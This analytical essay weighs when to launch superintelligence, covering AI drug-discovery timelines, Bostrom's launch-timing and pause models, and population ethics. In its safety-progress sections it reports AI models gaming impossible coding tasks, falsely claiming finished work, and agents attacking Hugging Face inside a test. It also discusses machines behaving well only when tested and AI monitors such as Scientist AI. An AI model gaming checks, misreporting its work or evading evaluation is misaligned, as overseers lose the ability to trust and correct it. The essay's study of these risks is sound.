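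The trial lengths fall within ranges from the FDA, the American drug regulator. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* reproduces those ranges. The half-year for review matches the FDA's current schedule for zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill. The second row is what remains of the 12.5 years.

| Stage | Usual time, in years | With AI as fast as rentosertib's | If everything except trials and review took no time |
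|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing a candidate | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Laboratory and animal tests, manufacturing, gaps between stages | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Phase 1 trial: is it safe? | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Phase 2 trial: does it seem to work? | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Phase 3 trial: does it work in a large group? | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Review by the regulator | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **12.5** | **10.5** | **5.5** |

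The last column overstates how much time a fast mind would save, because faster thinking doesn't speed up the biology of the animals being tested. Even with that overstatement, the drug would reach patients only 2.3 times as fast. If half the work in the second row still took as long as it does now, the total would be about 7.3 years.

Amodei replies that trials needn't stay this long. He thinks they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. The statistics support him. Suppose 12% of patients recover without a drug. A trial needs about 2,700 patients in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting the benefit of a drug that raises this to 15%. If the drug raises it to 70%, about a dozen in each group are enough. Zasocitinib had an effect about that large on psoriasis.

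But developers would still need large trials to find rare harms. To have a 95% chance of seeing a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, they must treat about 3,000 people. For some diseases, it also takes a long time to learn whether a treatment works. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough, but those trials could produce results quickly because volunteers were catching the virus every week. He accepts that ageing takes decades and says researchers would first need reliable measurements of how fast a person is ageing, so that a trial could end before its subjects grew old.

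A clever machine might help more by choosing better drugs than by saving time. By the FDA's figures, about 70% of drugs pass Phase 1, 33% of those pass Phase 2, and 25 to 30% of those pass Phase 3. For every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1, companies therefore run about 193 trials and get about six medicines. If a machine could pick only the drugs that would succeed, each would need three trials, so 193 trials would produce about 64 medicines, roughly ten times as many, even if each one took as long as before.

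Current AI may have begun to provide a small part of the benefit. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that 45% of drugs from biotech companies built around AI advance from Phase 2, compared with 29% across the industry. If Phase 3 success rates stayed the same, the same number of drugs entering Phase 2 would yield about 50% more medicines, but the data are limited. Bilodeau (2026) warns in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that a similar advantage in Phase 1 might not last through later testing.

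### What has reached patients

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Zasocitinib may be the first, with a decision due in early 2027. But Nimbus identified the compound in 2020 by combining machine learning with physics-based simulation, and the company's head of research rejects the phrase "first AI-approved drug" for it.

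China has conditionally approved mprosevir, a Covid-19 drug. *China's first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing*, in Global Times, gives the developers' account, in which a chemical method reduced 49 billion compounds to just over 100 and an AI model then cut these to nine within days. Six of the nine worked well in tests. The drug went from candidate to the end of its trials in three and a half years, compared with more than eight years in the table. It was probably faster partly because Covid-19 patients usually get better or worse within days.

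Rentosertib is a clearer test of what AI can contribute, because AI found both the target and the molecule. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on a placebo. The Phase 3 trial began in September 2026 and should report its main results in October 2029. Other candidates have failed, including Verge Genomics' treatment for the nerve disease ALS, which did not get beyond an early trial.

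Some of AI's most striking time savings affect only a small part of drug development. Buntz reports Anthropic's claim that the drug company Novo Nordisk used Claude to cut the time it takes to write clinical study documents from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. Ten weeks is about 1.5% of a 12.5-year development process.

Most recent AI discoveries have come in fields where researchers can check a result quickly, as Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges. Checking whether a drug cures people takes years.

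### The disputed enzyme

Anthropic says in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (23 September 2026) that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents searched a huge DNA database over 21 hours and picked out 3,500 examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. One agent noticed a repeating pattern next to the gene for an unusual version of the enzyme found in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembles CRISPR, which raised hopes of a new gene-editing tool. Anthropic says such an analysis could take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

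The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. Anthropic credits Claude with recognising the system around it, including the repeats and an additional protein. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his group had found those features more than a year earlier. He came across the enzymes in 2022. Another scientist in the field confirms that many colleagues knew of his work.

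Mestre had also shared drafts of his dissertation and of an unpublished paper with Claude, and he worries that Anthropic trained later models on them. Anthropic denies this, saying that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists have no access to them (*Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, The Irish Times, 2026). Mestre admits that he can't prove his work reached the model. He told CNN he now thinks it more plausible that people guided the search more than Anthropic's wording suggests.

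Some facts fit that explanation. The scientists gave the agents five example enzymes and did not describe their exact prompts. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, points out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. But Gustavo Sudre of King's College London sees a real change, because the agents had to judge for themselves what was interesting. Without the prompts and a record of what the agents did, outsiders can't tell how much of the credit belongs to Claude.

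Either way, the practical benefit so far is small. If Mestre's group would have published within a year, Claude produced the finding at most a year earlier. Anthropic still doesn't know what the system does, and its scientists need slow laboratory experiments to find out. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London doubts that robots will soon manage the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct.

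### Safer ways to get the same cures

Yudkowsky and Soares would rather use narrow AI to speed up work such as gene therapy and cancer vaccines. Specialised systems have a good record. AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, earned its makers a Nobel prize in 2024. Researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute have used Evo 1 and Evo 2, models trained on genomes, to design complete viruses that infect bacteria. CAS, a chemistry information service, reports that a mixture of these viruses overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus. It says that building and testing the designs, more than computing them, is now the main obstacle.

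Amodei thinks a tool of this kind leaves out most of a biologist's work. He wants a "virtual biologist" that plans experiments, directs robots or people to carry them out, and invents new methods.

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed something in between, called Scientist AI. It would know about many subjects but would have no goals of its own and take no actions. One part would produce theories to explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. A researcher could ask how likely a molecule is to damage the liver, but the system would not order the molecule or arrange the test.

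Bengio's group also wants to use Scientist AI to restrain agents. Suppose an agent tries to order a piece of DNA, and the rules forbid any action with more than a 0.1% chance of serious harm. If Scientist AI estimated the chance at 2%, the agent's software would block the order.

Leaving the actions to people might not slow medicine much. If a cell culture takes two weeks to grow, waiting a day for a researcher to choose the next step adds only about 7% to the time. The same wait would slow mathematics or programming far more, because a machine could try thousands of ideas in a day. So an agent's speed helps least in medicine, the field that supporters of the machine most often use to justify building it.

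Someone could easily turn such a system into an agent by writing a short program that repeatedly queries it for the action that would best achieve some aim and carries out each answer. Scientist AI would therefore need rules on its use as well as a safe design. In 2025 it was still a research plan, and its developers had yet to show that it could be as useful as the agents companies were selling.

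In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. AlphaFold is extremely good at its task, but it is narrow and does nothing by itself. A self-driving car acts by itself but only drives. Aguirre would encourage powerful tools like these and use limits on computing power, along with strict legal liability, to discourage systems that combine all three. His plan would rule out even a slightly superhuman machine if it acted on its own. But companies already sell agents with a fair amount of each property, so a government that adopted the plan now might have to restrict existing products.

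### Too slow, or not narrow for long

The machine would probably add little to what narrower AI can do for medicines that reach patients in the next ten years, because trials take up much of the development time and specialised systems already shorten the early stages. It could matter much more for problems nobody knows how to solve, above all ageing. Bostrom imagines regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's disease has destroyed and restoring old joints and arteries to a youthful state, and no current tool is close to doing either.

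If narrower AI could also solve those problems but took longer, many people would die in the meantime. Suppose the machine would bring rejuvenation after 10 years and narrower systems after 30. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 1.2 billion people would die in the extra 20 years. Under Bostrom's hazard rates and his assumption of 1,400-year lives, people now alive could expect an average of about 1,100 more years with the machine and 680 with the narrower systems. If the narrower systems carried no risk of their own, the machine would be worth building at a catastrophe probability of up to 38%. If the narrower systems took only 15 years, that limit would fall to 11%. Both limits are probably somewhat too high, because the model overstates how many people die during a delay.

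The limit is much higher if narrower AI could never end ageing. Amodei expects his compressed century to double the human lifespan to about 150, which would give an average person about 117 years left to live. If narrower systems could provide only 60 more years, the machine would be worth a risk of up to 49%. With lives of 1,400 years, the limit would be 96%. So the possibility of extreme longevity can justify a large risk, but only for someone who thinks the machine could achieve it and safer systems could not.

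General-purpose models may also end up running the narrower systems. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports a test in which Claude, a general-purpose model, ran existing protein-design software by itself. Of its 1,320 designs, 354 (about 27%) bound to their targets, compared with a typical rate of 10 to 15%. If general agents use specialised tools better than people do, drug companies will want the agents as well as the tools.

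General models are also improving whether or not medicine needs them to. Noahpinion expects steady progress, without an intelligence explosion, to make AI superhuman in most domains within a fairly small number of years. In that case, narrow tools could be a lasting substitute for the machine only if governments stopped companies from building it.

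## What waiting would buy

During a delay, some people will die before the machine could help them, but researchers will also have time to make a launch less dangerous. Whether to wait depends on how quickly the risk falls compared with how quickly people die.

### When to stop waiting

Let k be the yearly rate at which safety work lowers the catastrophe probability. A k of 0.1 means a fall of about 9.5% a year, so a 20% risk would become roughly 18% after one year. Suppose k is 0.1, today's risk is 50%, and the mortality hazards are Bostrom's, 1/40 a year before the launch and 1/1,400 after a successful one. If humanity waits another year, about 2.5% of people die, and each loses a 50% chance of 1,400 more years of life, an average loss of 17.5 years per person across the population. But the risk falls by almost five percentage points, which adds nearly 70 years per person, so waiting is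 much better. Once the risk is down to 19%, the loss and gain from waiting another year are both about 28 years per person, so it is time to launch.

In general, with p for the current risk, m₀ for the hazard before the launch and m₁ for the hazard after it, waiting is worthwhile as long as

k × p / m₁ + 1 > m₀ × (1 − p) / m₁.

The left side is the gain from a safer launch plus the year people live through while they wait. The right side is the loss to those who die. People should therefore launch when the risk has fallen to

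(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k).

In an appendix, Bostrom writes the same rule as a formula for the best launch date, which is ln[p₀ × (m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁)] / k years from now, where p₀ is today's risk. If the result is negative, the best time to launch is now. The table applies the rule to a starting risk of 50%, at which an immediate launch would give people 700 years of life on average.

| Rate of safety progress, k | Risk at which to launch | Best wait | Average years people now alive could expect |
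|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69% | none | 700 |
| 0.05 | 32% | 8.7 years | 770 |
| 0.1 | 19% | 9.5 years | 899 |
| 0.5 | 4.6% | 4.8 years | 1,190 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 1.9 years | 1,322 |

Very slow and very fast progress both favour an early launch. When k is 0.01, a year of waiting removes only half a percentage point of risk, which is not worth the deaths during that year. When k is 2, researchers remove nearly all the risk within two years, so waiting longer would achieve little. The longest wait, a little under ten years, comes when k is about 0.08.

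Bostrom's own tables use the fraction of the risk that disappears each year instead of k, so his figures differ slightly. He gives 9.4 years for progress of 10% a year and 3.9 years for 50%. (One entry in Bostrom's online table looks like a slip. It gives a wait of 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, but his formula gives 31.4.)

The rule can end the wait while the danger is still great. A critical post, *The go/no-go model is not meant to show...*, points out that if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the launch in Bostrom's model comes when the risk is still 32%. Average life expectancy would then be 774 years, compared with 700 from launching at once, but many people would not call the wait careful if it ended in a launch with a one-in-three chance of killing everyone.

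A discount rate is added to the rule's denominator, making it m₀ + k plus the rate. At 3% a year, someone who faces a 50% risk and a k of 0.01 should wait 29 years instead of launching at once. If life after the launch is also twice as good, launching at once is best again. So when safety improves slowly, the right date depends at least as much on how people value later years as on the research.

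### The price of a year

The model's death rate is 2.5% a year, about three times the real rate of 0.8%. This matters more here than in the now-or-never choice because the death rate determines how much is lost with each year of delay. The next table shows how fast safety must improve before any wait is worthwhile.

| Risk today | Lowest k that justifies waiting, at the model's death rate | At the real death rate |
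|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

At the real death rate, if the risk starts at 50% and k is 0.1, the best wait would be roughly 15 to 20 years instead of nine and a half. (It would be 20 if the death rate stayed at 0.8%, but that rate would rise as the people now alive grew older.) Bostrom's timing results therefore favour early launches more than they should, even if one accepts the rest of the model.

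Binder published a simpler timing model in 2021. As Bostrom describes it, Binder weighs the background risk that builds up while humanity waits against the one-off risk of the launch, and the best time to launch is when the chance of a good outcome is improving at a yearly rate equal to the background hazard. The launch risk at that point is m / (m + k), which matches Bostrom's rule if nobody dies after a successful launch.

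The two models give very different answers if m is the yearly chance that humanity dies out, rather than the chance that one person dies. If that chance is 0.1% and k is 0.1, the launch should wait until the risk falls to 1%, which takes 39 years from a starting risk of 50%. A government that put its yearly chance of being destroyed in a war at 1% would launch once the risk fell to 9%. Countries that feel threatened therefore have a reason to launch sooner than would be best for humanity.

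### A short pause once the machine exists

Bostrom doubts that k would stay constant. Until the machine exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can examine the machine itself, raise its abilities slowly while they look for faults, and use it to speed up their work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress then, followed by diminishing returns as researchers use up the easier ideas.

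In his scenarios, the risk falls at 70% a year for about the first four months after the machine becomes available, at 25% a year for the next year, at 5% or 10% a year for the five years after that, and then at 2% a year. If the rate in those five years is 5%, a 20% risk would drop to 14% after four months, 10% after 16 months and 8% after a little over six years. Most of the benefit comes early, so the best pause is usually short.

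Bostrom calculates the pauses with a 3% discount rate, life twice as good after the launch, and moderate risk aversion. If the machine were available today, the best pause would be about four months at a starting risk of 5%, 16 months at 20% or 50%, and just over six years at 80%. A starting risk of 50% would still be 26% at launch.

If people can also choose how quickly they build the machine, Bostrom finds that they should often build it fast and then pause before launching it, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one example, the risk starts at 20% and the machine would normally arrive in five years, with safety improving by 10% a year until then. The best plan is to build the machine at once, if possible, and launch it after a 16-month pause, with a 10% risk. Keeping to the normal schedule and pausing for four months would lower the risk to 8%, but the launch would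 come four years later.

The advice depends on the assumption that safety work speeds up sharply once the machine exists. Bostrom gives sensible reasons for this assumption, but the 70% figure is an illustration and nobody has measured it. If safety work went no faster after the machine arrived than before, people would have no safety reason to build it early.

Bostrom also assumes the machine is harmless until somebody launches it, although he grants there may be no single moment of launch. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a company test, and most of them ran on an unreleased model. A pause that kept a dangerous machine from customers while researchers used it would leave much of the danger in place. But if researchers couldn't use it, they would lose part of the burst of progress. A slightly superhuman machine suits Bostrom's plan better than a vastly superhuman one because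 people might still follow what it was doing, provided its makers stopped it from improving itself during the pause.

The best length for a pause also depends on how fast people are dying from other causes. Bostrom thinks that systems slightly weaker than the machine could make the world more dangerous, for instance by helping people make bioweapons. If that doubled the death rate, the best pause at an 80% starting risk would fall from just over six years to 2.6. A cure for ageing would have the opposite effect. If the death rate fell to that of healthy 20-year-olds before the launch, the best pause at the same risk would be 18 years, or 34 years at a discount rate of 1.5%. Even before a cure existed, people who were confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years could wait 50 years for a safer machine, because most of them would still be alive. Narrower medical AI would therefore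 save lives directly and also make a longer pause more worthwhile.

### Launching on test results

The length of a fixed pause doesn't depend on what researchers learn during it. Bostrom therefore adds a model in which nobody knows how dangerous the finished machine is. The risk could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, each equally likely, and researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A machine with a 20% risk fails a test 20% of the time.

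Before any test, the average risk is 50%. If researchers ran the first test straight away, a pass would lower their estimate to about 20% and a failure would raise it to about 80%. A second pass would lower it only to about 12%. Such tests quickly identify a terrible machine, but they barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, because a machine with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time. It would take about 20 passes in a row to make the 10% risk ten times as likely as the 20% risk.

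When tests are available, the best plan is to launch after good results and wait after bad ones. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, this lengthens the average pause from 3.9 years to about five and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because people can stop waiting once the results are good. Testing never improves the overall outcome by more than 4%, which Bostrom says is partly because his tests are few and insensitive.

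Real tests could also be worse than his, because a dangerous machine that could detect when it was being tested might behave well and pass every time.

### How fast safety is improving

The best evidence of rapid safety progress comes from AI systems that do the research themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to rid small open models of ten faults, including deception, flattery and power seeking. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model with it for about half an hour, and received a score on several public benchmarks. It then shared the result so the other agents could build on it.

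The score was how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed, averaged across benchmarks so that failing to improve on even one made the total zero. The agents never saw the test questions, and other copies of Claude checked their code for shortcuts. Chen and colleagues then tried the best methods on a benchmark the agents had not known about, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The methods reduced all ten faults on that benchmark and on the larger models, and nearly all of them in the conversations.

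Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, to each spend up to eight hours devising a method. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea, and did so for all seven faults the researchers worked on. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while the researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers had one attempt and no results to learn from. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so companies can afford to run many agents.

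In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a safety audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Researchers had earlier reported on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* that agents outperformed people at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. That task is close to the problem people would face with a machine more capable than they are.

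None of this gives a value for k. If the risk of catastrophe had fallen as fast as the deception score improved, k would be about 350, and the best wait starting from a 50% risk would be nine days. That is implausible because most of the danger may come from faults that no benchmark measures. When the agents in the main study worked on only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to others. Chen and colleagues also warn that the hardest faults may show up only after an agent has worked for days. Each experiment would then take far longer, and safety could improve more slowly than ability.

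A mixed case seems more realistic. Suppose that half of a 20% risk comes from faults researchers can measure, which they halve every year, and the other half from faults they can't measure, which shrink by 5% a year. The total risk falls by more than a quarter in the first year, to 14.5%, but by only about a twelfth in the fifth, to about 8%. Progress would then slow much as it does in Bostrom's phases. If the machine also became more powerful during the wait, the risk would fall more slowly still, or even rise.

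### Progress that only looks like progress

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if no agent tried to deceive them. Researchers can't release a powerful system to see how much harm it does, so they have to judge its safety from indirect signs, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. People often misread these signs, and agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people don't notice.

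The evidence may also be less independent than it looks. If five studies each had a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a system, and their errors were independent, the chance that all five were wrong would be about 0.03%. If their errors came from the same false assumption, that chance could be as high as 20%. Agents with the same training are likely to share assumptions. In most sciences, later experiments expose mistakes like this, but here the mistake might not be exposed until the system is launched.

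AI systems already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task 29% of the time. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance, but those agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

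Under the timing rule, if people believed that k was 0.5 when it was really 0.05, they would wait 4.8 years from a starting risk of 50% and launch believing the risk was under 5%, when it was actually 39%. In the model, this mistake reduces life expectancy by only about 12 years, because the correct policy would have been to launch at a risk of 32%. The mistake would matter much more to the many people who would accept a 5% risk but not a 39% one.

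Anthropic's experience with its own models has been mixed. In an alignment assessment of cybersecurity incidents, it found that a fault it calls biased reasoning had become less common across its released models over time, probably because of better training. But its checks before release had not revealed that the models had faults this severe. The company has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, and says the most worrying behaviour is still hard to find before release.

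This evidence supports a high k for known faults but is little help in estimating k for the rest. If the risk is 10%, the AI researchers' median estimate, even a short wait is worthwhile only if k is at least 0.22 at the model's death rate, or 0.06 at the real one. A k above 0.06 seems likely for the first year or two of serious work, but no one knows whether it would last for ten years.

### Would a rival build it anyway?

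If Clune is right that self-improving AI is inevitable, much of this arithmetic is pointless. In his newsletter, Noahpinion, Noah Smith quotes Vinge's 1993 argument that every advance in automation brings such large economic and military advantages that banning such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Smith is a little more hopeful. He thinks frightened governments could slow AI down but never stop it completely. Halving the speed of progress might delay an intelligence explosion from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030, which he calls "small potatoes" for anyone who expects a disaster.

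A few years matter in Bostrom's model. If a launch in 2032 carried a 50% risk and k was 0.1, waiting until 2037 would lower the risk to 30% and raise the average life expectancy of people alive in 2032 from 700 years to about 865. Smith has a better argument, which is that alignment research would fall behind at once in an intelligence explosion, and the AI would then decide its own aims. If he is right, k is close to zero once the explosion starts. But people could still use the extra years before it, and the agents' work in the August study suggests that alignment research can speed up along with AI, at least where people can check the results.

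The argument that a rival might launch first also depends on how likely that is. Suppose that a careful company could launch now at a 20% risk or wait two years and launch at 10%, while a careless rival would launch at 30% if it got there first. Waiting is less risky if the rival has less than a 50% chance of launching first. The careful company shouldn't wait if the rival is sure to beat it, but it can't justify launching now just by saying that somebody else might.

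A company that is ahead can also pause without letting anybody overtake it. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He says it is unclear who leads now and that any lead is only a few months. But in his scenarios, the first four months with the finished machine are enough to remove 30% of the risk. A longer pause would need an agreement, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban that covers every country.

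### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. For example, companies might move the work to less scrupulous countries or hide it. If the rules exempted national security, armies might take over the research, with less openness and perhaps less skill at alignment. Some governments might cheat on an international agreement, and false accusations of cheating could start a conflict.

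Supporters of a worldwide ban can answer that these are faults of a partial pause. Yudkowsky and Soares would ban advanced AI, the computing centres it needs, and research into better algorithms in every country. Bostrom accepts that an agreement with effective inspection could avoid some of the military dangers. But the inspectors would need great power over computing, and he fears such a system could become a step towards worldwide totalitarian rule. Inspectors would need less power under a narrower agreement. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, both sides could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that the biggest computing centres were idle.

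A pause could also make later progress more sudden. If chips and algorithms kept improving while companies stopped training new models, the first model after the pause could be far more capable than the last one before it, and people would have had no experience with intermediate systems. If effective computing power doubled every year, a four-year pause would be followed by a sixteenfold jump in that power. A ban on algorithm research would reduce this problem, but governments would also have to limit chip production. Amodei's proposal to slow development rather than stop it would avoid most of the problem, because people would still meet each new level of ability in turn.

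If a pause comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse another when it matters. Fewer people will also listen to the next warning if earlier ones are ignored and nothing terrible happens. *Pacing the Frontier* has a sensible answer, which is for governments to prepare the means of slowing down now and decide later when to use them.

A pause might also never end. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to getting into cold water, since a swimmer can fully intend to get in and still keep putting it off. Humanity could delay a launch year after year in the same way. Even without such procrastination, the people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting another few decades, because younger people with the same preference would replace them as they aged. Yudkowsky and Soares want superintelligence eventually, but the treaty they propose has no end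 date, and that goal gives later governments no guidance on when to stop waiting. A treaty could instead state in advance what evidence of safety would end the ban, though Bostrom warns that such standards are hard to write precisely.

Some of the harm would come from the campaign for a pause. Bostrom worries that it could turn a few people violent, draw governments' attention to AI as a strategic weapon, or drive companies to play down the risk and push safety researchers aside. He also allows that a failed campaign could do good, for instance if governments paid for more safety research as a compromise. He doesn't estimate how likely any of these effects are, so they are a reason to design a pause carefully but not to reject one.

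## Whose lives count, and who may take the risk

Two people can agree that a launch has a 10% chance of killing everyone and still disagree about whether to go ahead, because one counts only people alive today and the other also counts future generations.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom took the impersonal view and asked what humanity loses by developing slowly. By his lowest estimate, the galaxies around ours could support so many people that each second of delay in settling them loses 100 trillion possible lives. He still put safety ahead of speed, because a delay loses only a small part of that future, while extinction loses all of it. He concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

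A simple model gives the same result. Suppose that a successful launch opens up a future of T years, all equally good, and that a delay of d years uses up part of it. If the catastrophe probability is p₀ now and p₁ after the delay, waiting is better when

(1 − p₁) × (T − d) > (1 − p₀) × T.

If T is a billion years, removing a 1% risk is worth a delay of up to ten million years. Galaxies last for many billions of years, so an even longer delay could be worthwhile.

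Suppose that the machine carries a 10% risk today and that 50 years of safety work would halve it. The table uses Bostrom's hazard rates for people now alive and a billion years for humanity.

| Choice | Catastrophe probability | Average years left for people now alive | Expected future of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 10% | 1,260 | 900 million years |
| Launch in 50 years | 5% | 410 | 950 million years |

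On the person-affecting view, launching now is far better, because about 70% of the people now alive would die during the wait. Even at the real death rate of 0.8% a year, waiting would be worse for them, giving them about 930 years. On the impersonal view, waiting is better, because it gains 50 million years and loses 50.

The impersonal view doesn't always favour waiting, though. If humanity had a 0.1% chance each year of dying out from other causes, the chance of surviving both the 50-year wait and the launch would be 90.4%, hardly better than the 90% chance from launching now. At 0.2% a year, launching now would be safer.

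The impersonal view doesn't rule out the machine either. With a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, humanity can expect to last another 1,000 years. If a successful launch made that risk a thousand times smaller, humanity could expect to last a million years, and the now-or-never threshold would be 99.9%, higher than Bostrom's 97%. If the launch did nothing to protect humanity or improve life, no risk would be acceptable. So someone who holds this view should care less about whether the machine cures ageing soon than about whether it prevents wars and pandemics that could end humanity.

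### Objections to counting only people now alive

Suppose that everybody became infertile tomorrow but lived happily until they died. In an online comment on Bostrom's paper, one critic argued that almost any politician would call this a terrible catastrophe, yet it would be no loss under a model that counts only the welfare of existing people. Bostrom answered that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible people equally, since they spend far more on the living than on preventing climate change and leave large debts to their successors. This is true, but governments can care less about future people and still care whether there are any.

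A strict person-affecting view also faces what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. A decision to launch or wait would affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two, almost none of the people alive would have existed under the other choice. If a reckless launch left those people with poor lives that were still worth living, it would have made none of them worse off, since without it they would never have been born. The view therefore gives no reason to avoid such a launch for their sake.

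Supporters can reply that nobody misses out by never being born, and that it isn't selfish to help people who suffer now before creating more happy people. This is a serious moral position, though it would be less extreme if it took into account existing people's wish for humanity to survive, as Haggstrom suggests.

The harshest comment under the paper concerns a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. The reader who wrote it compared two deals. In the first, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. In the second, 97% of people are certain to die and the other 3% live for 1,400 years. The two deals have equal value in the simplest model. The reader called the second deal horrible but the first worse, because the second leaves about 240 million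 survivors who could have children and rebuild. By the reader's argument, anyone who accepts Bostrom's gamble should also accept killing most people to extend the lives of a few.

Bostrom replied that the model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable, and that it leaves out distribution and diminishing returns. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the consequences are the same. A lottery would give everyone the same chance, but it would leave some people dead and others with very long lives, which matters to anyone who cares about equal outcomes. The reader answered that the same comparison is also an objection to the more elaborate models, at whatever risk remains when they recommend a launch.

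Bostrom's reply is enough to rebut the accusation that his model endorses mass killing. People accept a small risk of death from traffic, but they would not accept a government that shot the same number of people each year to keep the roads open. But his reply doesn't answer the point about survivors. Extinction is worse than the same expected number of deaths in a population that survives, and his model gives that difference no weight.

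### Objections to counting everyone who might ever live

The impersonal view can require enormous sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. If the future would last a billion years, lowering the probability of catastrophe by one in a million would justify a delay of 1,000 years. At the present rate, about 62 billion people would die in that time, many of whom the machine might have saved. Few people would accept this, and an estimate of the risk could easily be off by one in a million.

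The result also depends on humanity lasting an extremely long time. If the yearly risk of extinction stayed at 0.1% even after a successful launch, the expected future would be 1,000 years, and cutting the launch risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about ten years instead of ten million. A long future might also be bad, and then making it more likely would do no good.

Parfit also pointed out that if we simply add up welfare, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose members all have excellent lives. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Some impersonal theories avoid it by giving less weight to additional people, but they have other odd consequences.

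Either view can be held in part. Jones's planner, for example, counts future people but discounts them heavily. Even someone who gives a billion-year future one ten-thousandth of its full weight would treat it as 100,000 years, so cutting the risk by one percentage point would still justify a delay of 1,000 years. Giving the impersonal view a little weight can therefore change the best launch date a great deal, if a future that long is realistic.

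### The old, the sick and the poor

An early launch would benefit some people alive today more than others. The table applies Bostrom's now-or-never rule to people with different numbers of years left to live, assuming each would live exactly that long without the machine.

| Years left without the machine | Highest tolerable risk, no discounting | Highest tolerable risk, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
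| 5 | 99.6% | 86% |
| 10 | 99% | 73% |
| 40 | 97% | 28% |
| 60 | 96% | 15% |

The difference is clearer when people can wait. Suppose that the risk is 20% now and would be 5% in ten years. A 20-year-old with a 0.1% chance of dying each year can expect 1,120 years if the launch happens now and about 1,327 if it happens in ten years. Somebody of about 85, with a 10% chance of dying each year, can also expect 1,120 years from launching now but only about 496 from waiting. For the same machine at the same risk, self-interest tells the younger person to wait and the older one to launch. (An old person may still prefer to wait for a grandchild's sake, as Bostrom notes.)

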